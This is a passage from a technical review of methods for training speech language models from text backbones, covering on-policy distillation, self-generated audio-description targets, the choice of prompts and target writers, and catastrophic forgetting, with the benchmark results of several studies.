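*Language-Aware Distillation for Multilingual Instruction-Following Speech LLMs with ASR-Only Supervision* tested the same two losses on six languages, with a different frozen backbone. A retrained DiVA scored 4.16 out of 5 on spoken English requests but 3.04 in Indonesian and 2.87 in Chinese. Giving each language its own set of adapter queries, with a small network to recognise the language, raised the Indonesian score to 3.71 and the Chinese score to 3.33. The backbone scored 4.02 in Indonesian and 4.21 in Chinese on written versions of the requests, so Chinese still scored much lower through the adapter than as text.

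### The 2024 user study

Held and colleagues also compared DiVA with Qwen2-Audio, the strongest of the other speech models on their benchmarks. They recruited 53 people through the research platform Prolific to record requests and choose between the two models' replies, which appeared in random order without the models' names. DiVA won 374 of 522 votes, or 72%, and 41 of the 53 people preferred it for most of their requests.

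Users clearly preferred DiVA, but it is less clear why. The two systems are built on different text models, and a better text model could win votes whatever the training method. On a test of spoken questions in ten regional accents, DiVA scored about 10 points above Qwen2-Audio. When Held and colleagues paired both families of text models with the same speech recogniser, Llama 3 led by 4 to 6 points, roughly half of that difference. The user study had no such control, covered only single requests, and compared systems that are now more than two years old.

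### Scoring answers that the model writes from audio

*Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (2026) goes beyond DiVA's first token by computing the forward KL against the frozen original backbone at every text position. But as with any fixed target, the teacher's context is the reference text, whereas a model in use continues from its own words, including its mistakes.

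Suppose somebody asks aloud how many minutes there are in two and a half hours. The fixed target answer begins, "Two hours is 120 minutes." If the audio model instead writes, "Two hours is 100 minutes," it has to continue from a sentence that appears in none of its targets. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use *exposure bias*. *On-policy distillation* addresses it by having the audio model, as the student, write the answer while a teacher model scores every token. The teacher receives the transcript and the student's words so far, and computes its own probabilities for the next token. It would give "100" a very low probability, and after that mistake it might give higher probabilities to words that begin a correction.

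*CORD* (2026), from Baidu and two Chinese universities, uses one model as both student and teacher. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model receives a spoken question and samples an answer of up to 200 tokens.
2. At each position *t*, the same model computes two sets of probabilities for the next token. Both depend on the answer so far, but one uses the recording and the other uses the written question.
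3. The reverse KL divergence from the audio probabilities to the text probabilities gives a penalty $D_t$ for that position.
4. The 20 positions with the largest penalties get double weight. A second factor falls steadily from 2 at the first token to 1 at the last. The product of the two is the weight $w_t$, and the token-level loss is $\sum_t w_t D_t$.
5. The model samples four answers from the recording and one from the written question. A separate judge model gives each spoken-question answer a reward of 1 if it agrees with the written-question answer and 0 if it doesn't. Training raises the probability of answers with above-average rewards and lowers that of the others.
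6. Training adds the two losses, updates the model and repeats the process with fresh answers.

The weighting came from an analysis of a multiple-choice test. Most tokens already matched well, with 80% of the divergences below 0.23. The large divergences were often at answer letters or words like "Therefore". The case for extra weight on early tokens is weaker, since the correlation between position and divergence was only −0.14.

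The training data was 80,000 mathematics problems read by a synthetic voice. The table gives accuracy on spoken questions. The average gap is how far, on average, this accuracy falls below the original model's accuracy on the same questions in writing.

| Model and training | MMSU (knowledge) | OpenBookQA (science) | GSM8K (mathematics) | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, original | 36.04 | 51.20 | 20.73 | 15.25 |
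| Fixed written answers | 36.47 | 49.49 | 33.68 | 11.36 |
| Forward KL | 36.77 | 48.21 | 36.05 | 10.90 |
| CORD | 38.06 | 52.77 | 36.20 | 8.90 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini, original | 52.31 | 72.30 | 43.75 | 10.86 |
| Fixed written answers | 54.68 | 74.72 | 27.89 | 14.55 |
| Forward KL | 53.12 | 72.08 | 46.57 | 9.72 |
| CORD | 57.63 | 77.74 | 47.56 | 6.00 |

The model wrote the fixed answers from the text questions, so the table also compares training on written answers with matching probabilities. Matching probabilities gave a slightly smaller gap for Qwen2-Audio and a much smaller one for Step-Audio 2 mini. The difference for Step-Audio 2 mini comes entirely from mathematics, where training on written answers seriously harmed performance. On the other two tests, written answers did better than forward KL. Matching probabilities therefore helped in some cases, but not consistently.

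CORD did best on every test, but it combines token scoring with the judge's rewards, and its ablation has no run with token scoring alone. With rewards alone, Qwen2-Audio reached 35.59 on GSM8K after 500 steps, close to CORD's final 36.20, but fell to 19.89 by step 1,000. Adding the token scores kept training stable for 3,000 steps. On mathematics, the token scores seem to have helped mainly by preventing this collapse.

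Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *X-OPD*, score only the token that the student actually picked. The score is the teacher's log-probability for the token minus the student's:

$$A_t = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid \text{transcript}, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid \text{audio}, y_{<t})$$

If the student gave "100" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave it 0.01, the score would be about −4.1, and training would make the student less likely to choose "100". The student is Qwen3-Omni and the teacher is a text-only Qwen3 model of the same size. Cao and colleagues trained the language model and froze the audio encoder and adapter, the reverse of DiVA's arrangement. They used about 28,000 requests in both spoken and written form.

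On three spoken benchmarks, the original student scored an average of 11.29% below the text-only model. X-OPD reduced this gap to 3.43%, while fine-tuning on the teacher's fixed answers widened it to 19.62%. A forward-KL baseline had a gap of 20.23%, but Cao and colleagues don't specify whose answers supplied its context.

Exposure bias can't explain all of these results. Training on fixed answers also increased the shortfall on written input, from 5.51% to 15.02%, so it damaged the language model in general. When Cao and colleagues used their method on written requests alone, the shortfall on speech still fell to 6.91%, so more than half of the improvement needed no audio. Training on the student's own answers protected existing abilities better than training on fixed answers did, and scoring answers to speech added a smaller gain.

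On-policy scoring can also introduce errors. *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used it to improve summaries of long recordings. When the teacher was the same model in text mode, quality on a 7-point scale rose from 5.02 to 5.36 on one test set but fell from 4.55 to 4.46 and from 4.69 to 4.13 on two others. Even with GPT-4o as the teacher, the student sometimes got stuck repeating a phrase, such as "How to Get Away" when asked to list the television shows in a conversation. The teacher scores each token given the words before it, so once a phrase has repeated several times, the teacher can also assign a high probability to another repetition. Ling and colleagues reduced the problem with further training on pairs of better and worse summaries, with GPT-4.1 judging each summary as a whole.

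They also found that the stronger teacher helped on all three test sets, whereas Cao and colleagues got worse results from a larger teacher. The tasks and students differ too much between the two studies to tell which result is more general.

Developers have since used the technique to train large speech models. *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (iFlytek Spark Audio Team, 2026) describes a version that computes reverse KL over a frozen text teacher's 64 most probable tokens, both for answers to speech and for answers to transcripts.

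A teacher that receives only the transcript still can't evaluate a response to tone, and it may score a concerned reply to a tearful "I'm fine" as a mistake. Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) therefore uses the text teacher where the text contains the relevant information, and adds a second reference that receives the recording, a frozen copy of the student from the start of the stage. This copy can help preserve the student's existing responses to tone, but new ones have to come from other training.

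## Describing sounds in text so the model can answer about them

A transcript leaves out details such as the speaker's age or a train passing in the background, and a recording of a helicopter has no speech to transcribe. Developers therefore give the backbone a written description of the whole sound in place of the audio.

### From labels to answers

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024) wrote such descriptions for speech in *DeSTA2*. They started from six public collections of expressive recordings and added a set with artificial noise and echo. The collections came with some labels, such as the speaker's accent or emotion. Specialist networks supplied others, including gender, background noise and the amount of echo in the room. The descriptions drew on 12 attributes, including the spoken words.

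The backbone, Llama 3 8B, then answered a single question, "What can you hear from the audio?", about every description. Its answers became the targets. The set had only 155 hours of speech and about 124,000 answers, and two GPUs were enough to train the adapter.

Lu and colleagues extended the method to sounds other than speech in DeSTA2.5-Audio, the 2025 successor. They combined 50 public datasets containing about 5,400 hours of speech, 1,000 hours of environmental sound and 500 hours of music. They replaced the single question with a pool of 4,000 prompts for speech and 3,000 for other sounds and music. Some prompts ask for a description, some ask the model to play a role, and others ask an open question, such as where the recording took place. Pairing each clip with several prompts produced 5 million training examples. Generating a full set of answers takes less than a day on one GPU.

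The table shows a complete record for the three-second clip from the start of this report, next to one for a sound without speech.

| Part of the record | Speech clip | Environmental sound |
|---|---|---|
| Time stamps | 00:00 to 00:03 | 00:00 to 00:10 |
| Content | "If not me, then who?" | A helicopter vibrates loudly |
| Labels | Emotion: sad; gender: female; pitch: normal; volume: very low; speaking speed: slow; duration: 3s | None |
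| Prompt | "Describe the core of the clip with brevity." | "Describe this audio's character." |
| Target (Llama 3.1's answer) | "A melancholic, introspective tone, questioning one's identity and purpose." | A loud, vibrating sound, probably from a helicopter's rotor blades |

In training, the adapter summarises each clip in 64 vectors, using information from four depths of the Whisper encoder. The backbone also gets an automatic transcript of any speech, so the vectors mainly have to convey everything except the words.

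The target for the speech clip reflects only the sadness and the question from the clip's description, not the speaker's gender, her pitch or her speed. A different prompt could bring out those details, which is one reason to have thousands of prompts.

### Where the method wins and where it trails

Lu and colleagues compared their models with two systems that pass only text to Llama 3.1. One passes a transcript of the recording, and the other adds a caption of the sound, which DeSTA2.5-Audio produces. The table also includes Qwen2-Audio, which Alibaba trained on 510,000 hours of audio.

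| System | Dynamic-SUPERB | MMAU | SAKURA, direct | SAKURA, reasoning | VoiceBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript, then Llama 3.1 | 51.71 | 47.60 | 40.20 | 37.40 | 77.48 |
| Transcript and caption, then Llama 3.1 | 60.97 | 51.10 | 59.45 | 51.30 | not tested |
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.69 | 49.20 | 81.20 | 49.10 | 55.80 |
| DeSTA2 | 56.78 | 50.40 | 63.00 | 57.10 | 69.31 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 69.53 | 57.50 | 76.65 | 69.85 | 74.52 |

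DeSTA2.5-Audio came first on both Dynamic-SUPERB, which has 48 classification tasks on speech, and MMAU, which has multiple-choice questions on speech, sounds and music. SAKURA pairs direct questions, such as which animal is making a sound, with reasoning questions, such as whether that animal is a mammal. Qwen2-Audio did better than DeSTA2.5-Audio on the direct questions, but its score fell 32 points when it had to combine the sound with general knowledge, compared with 7 points for DeSTA2.5-Audio. The backbone had learned from text which animals are mammals, and DeSTA2.5-Audio could still use that knowledge when the input was a sound.

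DeSTA2.5-Audio also kept the backbone's ability to follow instructions. Speech-IFEval measures how often a model follows instructions about an answer's form, such as a length limit, whether or not it interpreted the audio correctly. DeSTA2.5-Audio scored 93.89%, about the same as the reference system with transcripts (93.52%), while Qwen2-Audio scored 47.11%.

On VoiceBench, however, DeSTA2.5-Audio scored 3 points below the system that transcribes the request and gives Llama the text. Most of these tasks depend only on the words. The largest gap was on spoken factual questions, where DeSTA2.5-Audio scored 60.04 and the simpler system scored 70.43, though DeSTA2.5-Audio did slightly better on science questions. Recognition errors probably didn't cause the gap, because both systems get their transcripts from the same version of Whisper. More likely, the extra audio vectors made the backbone's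 answers a little worse, or the two systems' general instructions differed. When only the words of a request matter, the simpler system is still the better choice.

DeSTA2.5-Audio also scored lower than the transcription system in a few parts of a larger benchmark with 180 tasks, including those on sound quality, speech disorders, and phonetics and prosody. Lu and colleagues suspect that their training data contains too little information about the features these tasks depend on.

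### The description limits what the targets can teach

Once the backbone has the description and the prompt, it writes the target without any further access to the recording. Let *A* be the recording, *D* its description, *P* the prompt and *Y* the target. For a given prompt, these form a Markov chain, *A* → *D* → *Y*, in which the recording can influence the target only through the description. The data-processing inequality then says that

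$$I(A;Y \mid P) \le I(A;D \mid P)$$

Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The backbone wrote the target from the description, so the two together hold no more information about the recording than the description does alone. The target alone can't hold more than the two together, so it can't hold more than the description.

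Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of four kinds of recording: slow and fast knocking on wood, and slow and fast knocking on metal. Identifying the kind takes two bits. If the descriptions name only the material, they carry one bit, so the targets that the backbone writes from them carry at most one. Slow and fast knocking on wood then have the same description, and the loss is lowest when the model gives both the same distribution of answers. This holds even if the prompt asks about the speed, because the backbone could only have guessed or declined to answer.

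More prompts can bring out more of what a description contains, but even a thousand answers generated from "somebody knocks on wood" would give no reliable information about how fast the knocking is. The earlier problem with tone is a special case of this limit, in which the description is only the transcript.

Descriptions can also be too coarse. Lu and colleagues gave DeSTA2 a 2.8-second clip of someone saying "Thank you for calling. Goodbye." and asked it to work out the speaking rate step by step. The model counted the five words correctly but put the length at 2 seconds, citing whole-second time stamps, so it answered 2.5 words per second instead of about 1.8. Its training descriptions also used whole-second time stamps, which seem to be the source of the rounded length.

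The inequality applies to what the targets can teach, but the adapter's vectors may contain more. An encoder's earlier training may leave other features in the signal, and some of these may reach the vectors by accident. Some of the speaking style survived this way in Kang and colleagues' transcript-trained model. A described feature can also partly reveal an undescribed one, as when a high-pitched voice suggests that the speaker is a child.

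A model trained on descriptions can still do better than a system that answers from them. On tasks about emotion and manner of speaking, DeSTA2.5-Audio scored 63.71, while the text system that used its captions scored 45.93. A caption has to leave out some details before anyone has asked a question. The adapter's vectors can keep more, because training on many clips and prompts rewarded the adapter for passing on every feature that the descriptions name.

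Some of the information in the vectors doesn't reach the model's answers. Lu and colleagues compared the backbone's internal vector for each clip with its vectors for sentences such as "The speaker is a male", and chose the closest match. This identified the speaker's gender 95.2% of the time, compared with 89.2% when they asked the model. For emotion, matching was less accurate than asking (56.2% compared with 62.2%), perhaps because the model could also use the speaker's words when it answered.

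Lu and colleagues accept that text can't capture every acoustic detail. They suggest learning what descriptions miss from audio targets and human preferences.

### Complete targets can still fail

Using the description itself as the target keeps all the information, but lost information isn't the only concern. Lu and colleagues tried this target for DeSTA2, along with several others made from the same labels.

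| Target for each recording | Dynamic-SUPERB |
|---|---|
| Backbone's caption, written under a system prompt from an earlier project | 7.24 |
| The description itself | 33.13 |
| Three questions and answers from Llama 3 70B | 50.33 |
| One question and answer from Llama 3 70B | 50.56 |
| Backbone's free answer to "What can you hear from the audio?" | 56.78 |

Models trained on descriptions tended to ignore the user's instruction and describe the sound instead, much as models trained on transcripts kept transcribing. Training targets therefore have to include the information about the sound in a form that still lets the backbone use it for other tasks.

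The first row shows a risk of self-generated targets in general. The same backbone wrote those captions, but under a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the input. The resulting model mostly gave captions whatever the question was, and the benchmark counted them as wrong. Using the same backbone to write the targets didn't prevent this failure, and the conditions under which it wrote them mattered a great deal.

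The rows for Llama 3 70B differ from the last row in both the author and the type of target, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Training more on the same clips, by tripling the number of questions per recording, raised the score on noisy and distorted speech from 46.50 to 54.03 but weakened language ability, lowering the score on spoken content from 77.27 to 64.95.

### The case for giving no instruction

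A prompt may shape the adapter in unwanted ways, and one way to avoid this might be to have the backbone write its targets without a prompt. *AzeroS*, from Tencent AI Lab, argues for this under two conditions. The text stand-in must replace the recording as fully as possible, and the backbone must mention everything in that text when given it without an instruction. If the backbone leaves things out, the fallback is an instruction such as "Describe the audio".

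The argument is that if one kind of instruction always leads to one kind of answer, the model can predict much of the target from the instruction and neglect the audio. Without an instruction, the model can lower the loss only by using the audio. The adapter should then learn to represent the audio so that the backbone processes it just as it would the full description and can apply any later instruction to it.

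*AzeroS* calls the resulting generalisation theoretically the best, but its reasoning does not prove this. Two inputs can produce the same reply with one prompt, or with no prompt, and different replies with another. DiVA, also trained without instructions, illustrates the risk because it could not follow written requests when trained with its output loss alone.

The Tencent team tested the idea on 3,548 hours of speech, using only the transcripts at first. They kept the backbone, Qwen2.5 7B, frozen and gave the model no automatic transcript alongside the audio. The targets below come from an acted line, "What shall we do if they suddenly walk in on us?"

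| Type of target | Target for this line | Spoken factual questions | OpenBookQA (science) | VoiceBench overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The line itself | 4.52 | 24.62 | 22.26 |
| Backbone's reply to "Repeat the above content" | The line, after a short preamble | 45.75 | 34.07 | 57.89 |
| Backbone's reply with no instruction | A list of advice, such as covering up or using a door chime | 55.70 | 59.34 | 68.70 |

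The jump from 22.26 to 57.89 is surprising, because the first two kinds of target contain nearly the same words. *AzeroS* attributes it to small changes the backbone makes to the wording. For example, when a Chinese speaker said she had never been to the Wuyi Mountains, the backbone "repeated" that *you* have never been there. To predict such changes, the model has to treat the speech as something a person is telling it rather than just transcribe it.

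The further rise to 68.70 is weaker evidence against instructions. Repeating a sentence is a very narrow task, so the comparison may show only that open-ended replies make better training targets than repetitions. VoiceBench also favours the uninstructed model because it tests the same task the model was trained on, answering spoken requests.

A second experiment used a broader instruction. The Tencent team first trained the adapter for the words on 22,383 hours of speech and froze it. They then trained another adapter, connected to a voice encoder, on the 3,548 hours labeled for gender, age or emotion. They trained one version on replies to "Describe all the information you can hear" and the other on replies generated without an instruction.

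The two versions scored 72.22 and 72.27 on VoiceBench. The adapter for the words was frozen in both, so this near-tie is weak evidence about the effect of instructions. AIR-Bench is more useful because its written questions cover the voice as well as the words. On its multiple-choice part, the uninstructed version averaged 77.68% and the instructed one 75.09%. Most of the advantage came from recognising gender (83.18% against 74.85%) and age (64.00% against 57.20%).

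The stated conditions don't explain this advantage very well. The text stand-ins were incomplete. They had only three kinds of label besides the words, and many recordings lacked some of these. The backbone's replies didn't always mention the labels either. The speaker who hadn't visited the Wuyi Mountains was labelled as a young woman, but the uninstructed reply praised the scenery and tea without mentioning her age or gender, while the instructed reply mentioned both. Yet the model trained on uninstructed replies was better at recognising age and gender. Perhaps training with a single instruction ties the labels to that wording and makes them harder to use when the question changes.

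The Tencent team trained the final model's voice adapter on a mixture of replies to labelled transcripts and replies to plain ones. The model scored 73.13 on VoiceBench, about 3 points below the 76.05 of a system that transcribes the speech for the same backbone. DeSTA2.5-Audio had the same shortfall with a different backbone. On AIR-Bench, the Tencent model scored higher than the transcription system, at 77.25% against 59.98%.

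Written requests can also contain information that speech lacks. When the team removed quotation marks, colons and similar punctuation from the written questions in BBH, a set of reasoning problems, the backbone's score fell from 80.00 to 56.30, the same score the final model got on the spoken versions. Some of the gap between a speech model and its backbone on written text therefore comes from punctuation missing in the spoken questions rather than from the adapter.

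### When the backbone keeps its replies short

People usually want a voice assistant to be brief, and a brief reply leaves things out. To examine this case, the Tencent team added a system prompt when the backbone wrote its targets, instructing it to act as a virtual human, reply naturally, pretend that it could hear the audio and use the labels only when necessary. The reply to the line about somebody walking in now called it "a funny worry" and suggested starting a game or giving them a big smile. This suits a cheerful speaker, but nothing in the reply indicates that the speaker was labeled as a man.

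The model trained on such replies scored 70.85 on VoiceBench, down from 72.27, and 65.27 on OpenBookQA, down from 70.33. It also got worse at recognising age. *AzeroS* concludes that the adapter learned to discard information that the targets left out.

To repair this, the team mixed in targets that the backbone wrote when asked, under the same system prompt, to describe everything it could hear. For the same line, it now said that it heard a male voice with a happy tone. The extra data raised VoiceBench to 71.42 and OpenBookQA to 67.69, recovering a little under half of each loss.

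Discarded details plausibly explain the drop in age recognition, but not the drop on the science questions. Answering those questions doesn't require knowing the speaker's age or mood, and the words should still have reached the backbone if the team froze the adapter for the words as before. A change in style seems a more likely cause. Even without the system prompt, the trained model replied in the short, friendly style of its targets, so its audio vectors must have carried that style into every conversation. The model may be worse at working through a multiple-choice question when it replies in a chatty style. *AzeroS* treats the change as a success because a developer may want it, but the style is also another hidden instruction, which later users can't remove by changing the written prompt alone.

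### No prompt, one prompt or thousands

Lu and colleagues recommend the opposite, that developers use as many prompts as they can. They trained two models on targets for the same audio descriptions, from a subset of 500,000 examples. One model's targets used the varied prompts, and the other's used only "What can you hear from the audio?"

| Prompts in training | Dynamic-SUPERB | MMAU | SAKURA, direct | SAKURA, reasoning | Speech-IFEval |
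|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 66.10 | 54.40 | 72.45 | 61.25 | 91.51 |
| One | 61.71 | 50.10 | 55.95 | 49.85 | 90.09 |

Varied prompts scored higher than the single prompt on all five measures, though the single prompt did better on Dynamic-SUPERB's speaker tasks (55.60 against 52.70). The model trained with one prompt still followed formatting instructions almost as often, so it hadn't been limited to writing captions. Its main weakness was answering specific questions about a sound. A general caption may mention a dog only in passing, while the whole training target depends on the dog when the prompt asks about it.

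Part of the benefit may come from more varied answers rather than from the varied prompts themselves. With the sampling settings that Lu and colleagues used, repeating a clip with the same prompt gives nearly identical targets, so the model sees fewer distinct examples. Testing the single prompt with several different answers from the backbone would separate the two effects.

The two findings are compatible, since a single instruction did worse in both. *AzeroS* compared one instruction with none, and Lu and colleagues compared one with thousands. Neither team compared no instruction with thousands using the same backbone and descriptions, which is the comparison a developer would need.

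Comparing the finished systems doesn't settle the matter either, because they differ in their backbones, encoders and training data. In the Tencent team's tests, DeSTA2.5-Audio scored 66.04 on VoiceBench, well below both the new model's score and the 74.52 that Lu and colleagues had measured. Most of the drop from 74.52 was in open-ended conversation, while the scores on multiple-choice questions were close to the original ones. Lu and colleagues had told the model to act as a voice assistant in that benchmark, so a different system prompt could explain much of the drop. On the multiple-choice part of AIR-Bench, the two systems scored almost the same, at 76.72% and 77.25%.

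Leaving out the instruction is reasonable for speech addressed to an assistant, since the model can reply to the words themselves and its replies will vary with them. It is much harder to justify for music and environmental sound, which the Tencent experiments didn't include. A backbone given only the text "a helicopter vibrates loudly" has no request to answer and might reply about aviation in general. Prompts let developers direct the answer towards the sound, and a large pool of them keeps the model from relying on any one wording.

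## Whether a model learns better from its own wording than from another model's

Lu and colleagues have the backbone write the answers because they think another model's wording interferes with learning to hear. Any capable language model could write answers from the descriptions and prompts, and a larger one might write better ones.

### What another writer's wording adds to the loss

Suppose a writer produces the target *y* with probability *P*(*y*), and the learner gives it probability *Q*(*y*). Averaged over many targets, the loss splits into two parts:

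$$-\sum_y P(y)\log Q(y) = \underbrace{-\sum_y P(y)\log P(y)}_{H(P)} + \underbrace{\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

The first part is the writer's *entropy*, which is higher when its answers vary more. The second part is the KL divergence from writer to learner, which is the only part that training the learner can reduce.

Suppose the adapter already conveys perfectly that the speaker in a recording sounds sad. The backbone would write "The speaker sounds sad" 80% of the time and "A sad voice is speaking" 20% of the time. An external writer uses the first sentence 10% of the time and the second 90%. The divergence is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2), or about 1.15 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The loss would fall by that amount if the backbone's probabilities for the two sentences changed to match the external writer's, even though the adapter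 has nothing left to learn about the sound.

| Who writes the target | Entropy | Mismatch (KL) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone, at its ordinary probabilities | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Backbone, always its likelier sentence | 0 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| External writer | 0.325 | 1.146 | 1.471 |

The second row has the lowest loss but not the lowest mismatch, so low perplexity doesn't guarantee a perfect match. The models that wrote Lu and colleagues' targets almost always picked their most likely token, so their entropies were close to zero and differences in perplexity mostly reflect mismatch. Compared with the backbone's own targets, the loss was higher by 0.31 nats per token on targets from Llama 3.1 70B, 0.79 on those from Qwen2.5, and 1.10 on those from Gemma 3.

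When the backbone is frozen, the adapter can lower this part of the loss only by encoding the other model's style in its vectors, where the style acts as another hidden instruction.

The formula doesn't prove that this does any harm. An adapter might pick up the style early and spend the rest of the training on the sound. Some of the mismatch is also in content rather than style. Qwen's answer for the three-second clip included details of the voice that Llama's left out, so an adapter that has to predict Qwen's answer gets more training on the voice. Only an experiment can show whether that gain outweighs any harm from the unfamiliar wording.

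### Changing only the writer

Lu and colleagues ran such an experiment on a subset of 500,000 examples. They kept the recordings, descriptions and prompts fixed and changed only the model that wrote the targets. Each version trained for ten epochs (passes through the data) with the same settings. They also trained a Qwen backbone on its own targets, and two Llama versions with LoRA.

| Backbone | Writer of the targets | Perplexity | Dynamic-SUPERB | MMAU | SAKURA, direct | SAKURA, reasoning | Speech-IFEval |
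|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Itself | 1.61 | 66.10 | 54.40 | 72.45 | 61.25 | 91.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 2.20 | 69.44 | 52.00 | 75.70 | 67.35 | 89.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | 3.54 | broke down | broke down | broke down | broke down | broke down |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | 4.85 | 58.18 | 47.50 | 52.70 | 32.25 | 90.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Itself | 1.27 | 69.94 | 57.30 | 78.30 | 68.65 | 88.49 |
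| Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA | Itself | 1.61 | 66.52 | 55.50 | 71.50 | 64.85 | 91.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA | Qwen2.5 7B | 3.54 | 69.43 | 55.60 | 58.75 | 52.85 | 84.07 |

The Llama model trained on Qwen's answers began to produce repetitive or meaningless text after the fourth epoch. The answers themselves weren't bad, since a Qwen backbone learned well from them.

Training on Gemma's answers caused no breakdown, but the model became much worse at recognizing sounds. Its score fell by 20 points on direct questions about sounds and by 29 on reasoning questions. On tasks about the meaning of speech, it scored almost the same as the model trained on its own answers (70.33 compared with 70.50), probably because the backbone also gets an automatic transcript.

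The unfamiliar wording mostly damaged the model's ability to understand audio. Its ability to follow instructions barely changed, at 90.92 compared with 91.51. Lu and colleagues present self-generated targets as a way to preserve the ability to follow instructions, but that ability was at little risk because the backbone was frozen.

Some of that damage is in the backbone's internal vectors. When Lu and colleagues matched these vectors to descriptive sentences, the match gave the right animal 26.2% of the time for the Gemma-trained model and 65.4% for the model trained on its own answers, compared with 11.1% by chance. The Gemma-trained model's vectors held most of the information about the speaker's gender, but the model often failed to use it. Matching gave the right gender 83.4% of the time, while the model answered correctly only 62.4% of the time when asked.

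Perplexity doesn't predict these results very well. Gemma's targets were further from Llama's style than Qwen's were, yet Qwen's caused the breakdown.

The results for the 70B model also count against the paper's general claim that models trained on their own targets "consistently outperform" those trained on another model's, even a stronger one's. Targets from Llama 3.1 70B did better than the model's own on three of five tests (Dynamic-SUPERB and both SAKURA tests) and worse on MMAU and Speech-IFEval. Elsewhere, Lu and colleagues say more cautiously that the larger model's targets don't improve every task.

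Each version has only one reported score, with no repeated runs or error bars. Another comparison in the table gives a rough idea of how much the scores can move. Adding LoRA to the model trained on its own answers changed its Dynamic-SUPERB average by only 0.4 points, but its score rose by 8.7 on speaker tasks and fell by 6.9 on spoken content. The 70B writer's leads of 3 to 6 points could therefore be partly luck, though luck is unlikely to explain the drops of 20 and 29 points. The breakdown is harder to judge, because a single training run can fail for incidental reasons, and nobody has reported whether it recurs with a different random seed or a lower learning rate.

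The experiment gives good evidence that training on answers from a model whose wording is very different from the backbone's can do serious harm, but it doesn't show that the backbone's own answers are the best training data. The 70B model comes from the same family, so its wording is fairly close to the backbone's, and its answers may be better. A developer with access to a larger model from the backbone's family has reason to try both models' answers.

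### Letting the backbone absorb the style

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, gives the backbone a limited way to change. It leaves a large weight matrix *W* frozen and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a *rank* of 8, *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 weights. Lu and colleagues added matrices of this rank to the attention part of every layer, which raised the number of trainable parameters from 131 million to 140 million.

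With LoRA, the Llama model no longer broke down when trained on Qwen's targets. It scored 69.43 on Dynamic-SUPERB and 55.60 on MMAU, at least as high as the LoRA model trained on its own targets. But its Speech-IFEval score of 84.07 was 10.11% below the text-only reference system's in relative terms, compared with 2.52% for the LoRA model trained on its own targets.

A plausible explanation is that the LoRA matrices learn Qwen's style, which leaves the adapter free to learn about the sound. But the matrices stay active for every request, so even an instruction to answer in under 20 words is processed by a backbone that training has pushed towards Qwen's style. When the model trains on its own answers, it has no foreign style to learn, and LoRA makes little difference.

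Lu and colleagues didn't test this directly, as they could have by switching off the matrices after training. But they point to earlier systems, such as SALMONN, that recovered instruction-following when developers weakened the matrices. *Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that LoRA changes a model less than full fine-tuning does, so external targets could do more damage in a speech system that trains the whole backbone.

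LoRA didn't fully restore audio perception either. With LoRA, the Qwen-trained model scored 58.75 on the direct SAKURA questions, against 71.50 for the model trained on its own targets, although Lu and colleagues list these questions among the tasks on which the Qwen-trained model did comparably well.

The detailed scores also suggest that it matters which facts the model writing the training answers chooses to mention. On tasks about emotion and manner of speaking, the two Llama models trained on Llama's own varied answers scored 59.50 and 57.50. The two models trained on Qwen's answers scored lower, at 46.86 with a Qwen backbone and 45.43 with a Llama backbone. But on noisy and distorted speech, the models trained on Qwen's answers did better, scoring 72.42 and 70.82 against 56.89 and 61.82. So the Llama model trained on Qwen's answers had roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as the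 Qwen model. Perhaps Qwen's answers mention noise more often and emotion less often, which someone could check by counting the mentions of each.

### Forgetting in text-only models

Researchers have more often compared a model's own wording with wording from other sources in text models. These experiments change the backbone's weights, so they are more relevant to speech models trained with LoRA than to those where only an adapter is trained.

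*MixSD* (2026) states the common hypothesis that learning a token the model already gives high probability requires very little change to its weights, while learning an unlikely token requires a larger change that can disrupt other behaviour. On this account, a model forgets more when the training tokens are less likely under it.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, tested this with small models trained on Python problems or competition mathematics. They trained some versions on the dataset's reference solutions, some on the model's rephrasings of those solutions, and some on solutions the model wrote itself, which they checked for correctness. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B after training on Python, with changes relative to the original model. The other tasks cover mathematics, science and database queries.

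| Training solutions | Perplexity | Change on Python | Average change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | 4.83 | −2.23% | −34.71% |
| Reference solutions, rephrased by the model | 1.69 | −9.58% | −5.32% |
| The model's own | 1.16 | +1.55% | +3.09% |
| Reference solutions, skipping unlikely tokens | not reported | +3.20% | −0.16% |

The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 72.55% to 18.50% after training on the reference solutions, but training on its own solutions caused no such loss.

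The last row suggests that a model doesn't have to write the training text itself. Wu and colleagues kept the reference solutions but left out of the loss every token with a perplexity above 2.5, meaning that the original model had given it a probability below 0.4. This removed roughly a fifth to a quarter of the tokens and prevented nearly all of the forgetting. It took minutes, whereas generating and checking new solutions took many hours. For speech, this would be a faster alternative to having the model generate its own targets, though the unlikely tokens may be the ones that carry new information about a sound.

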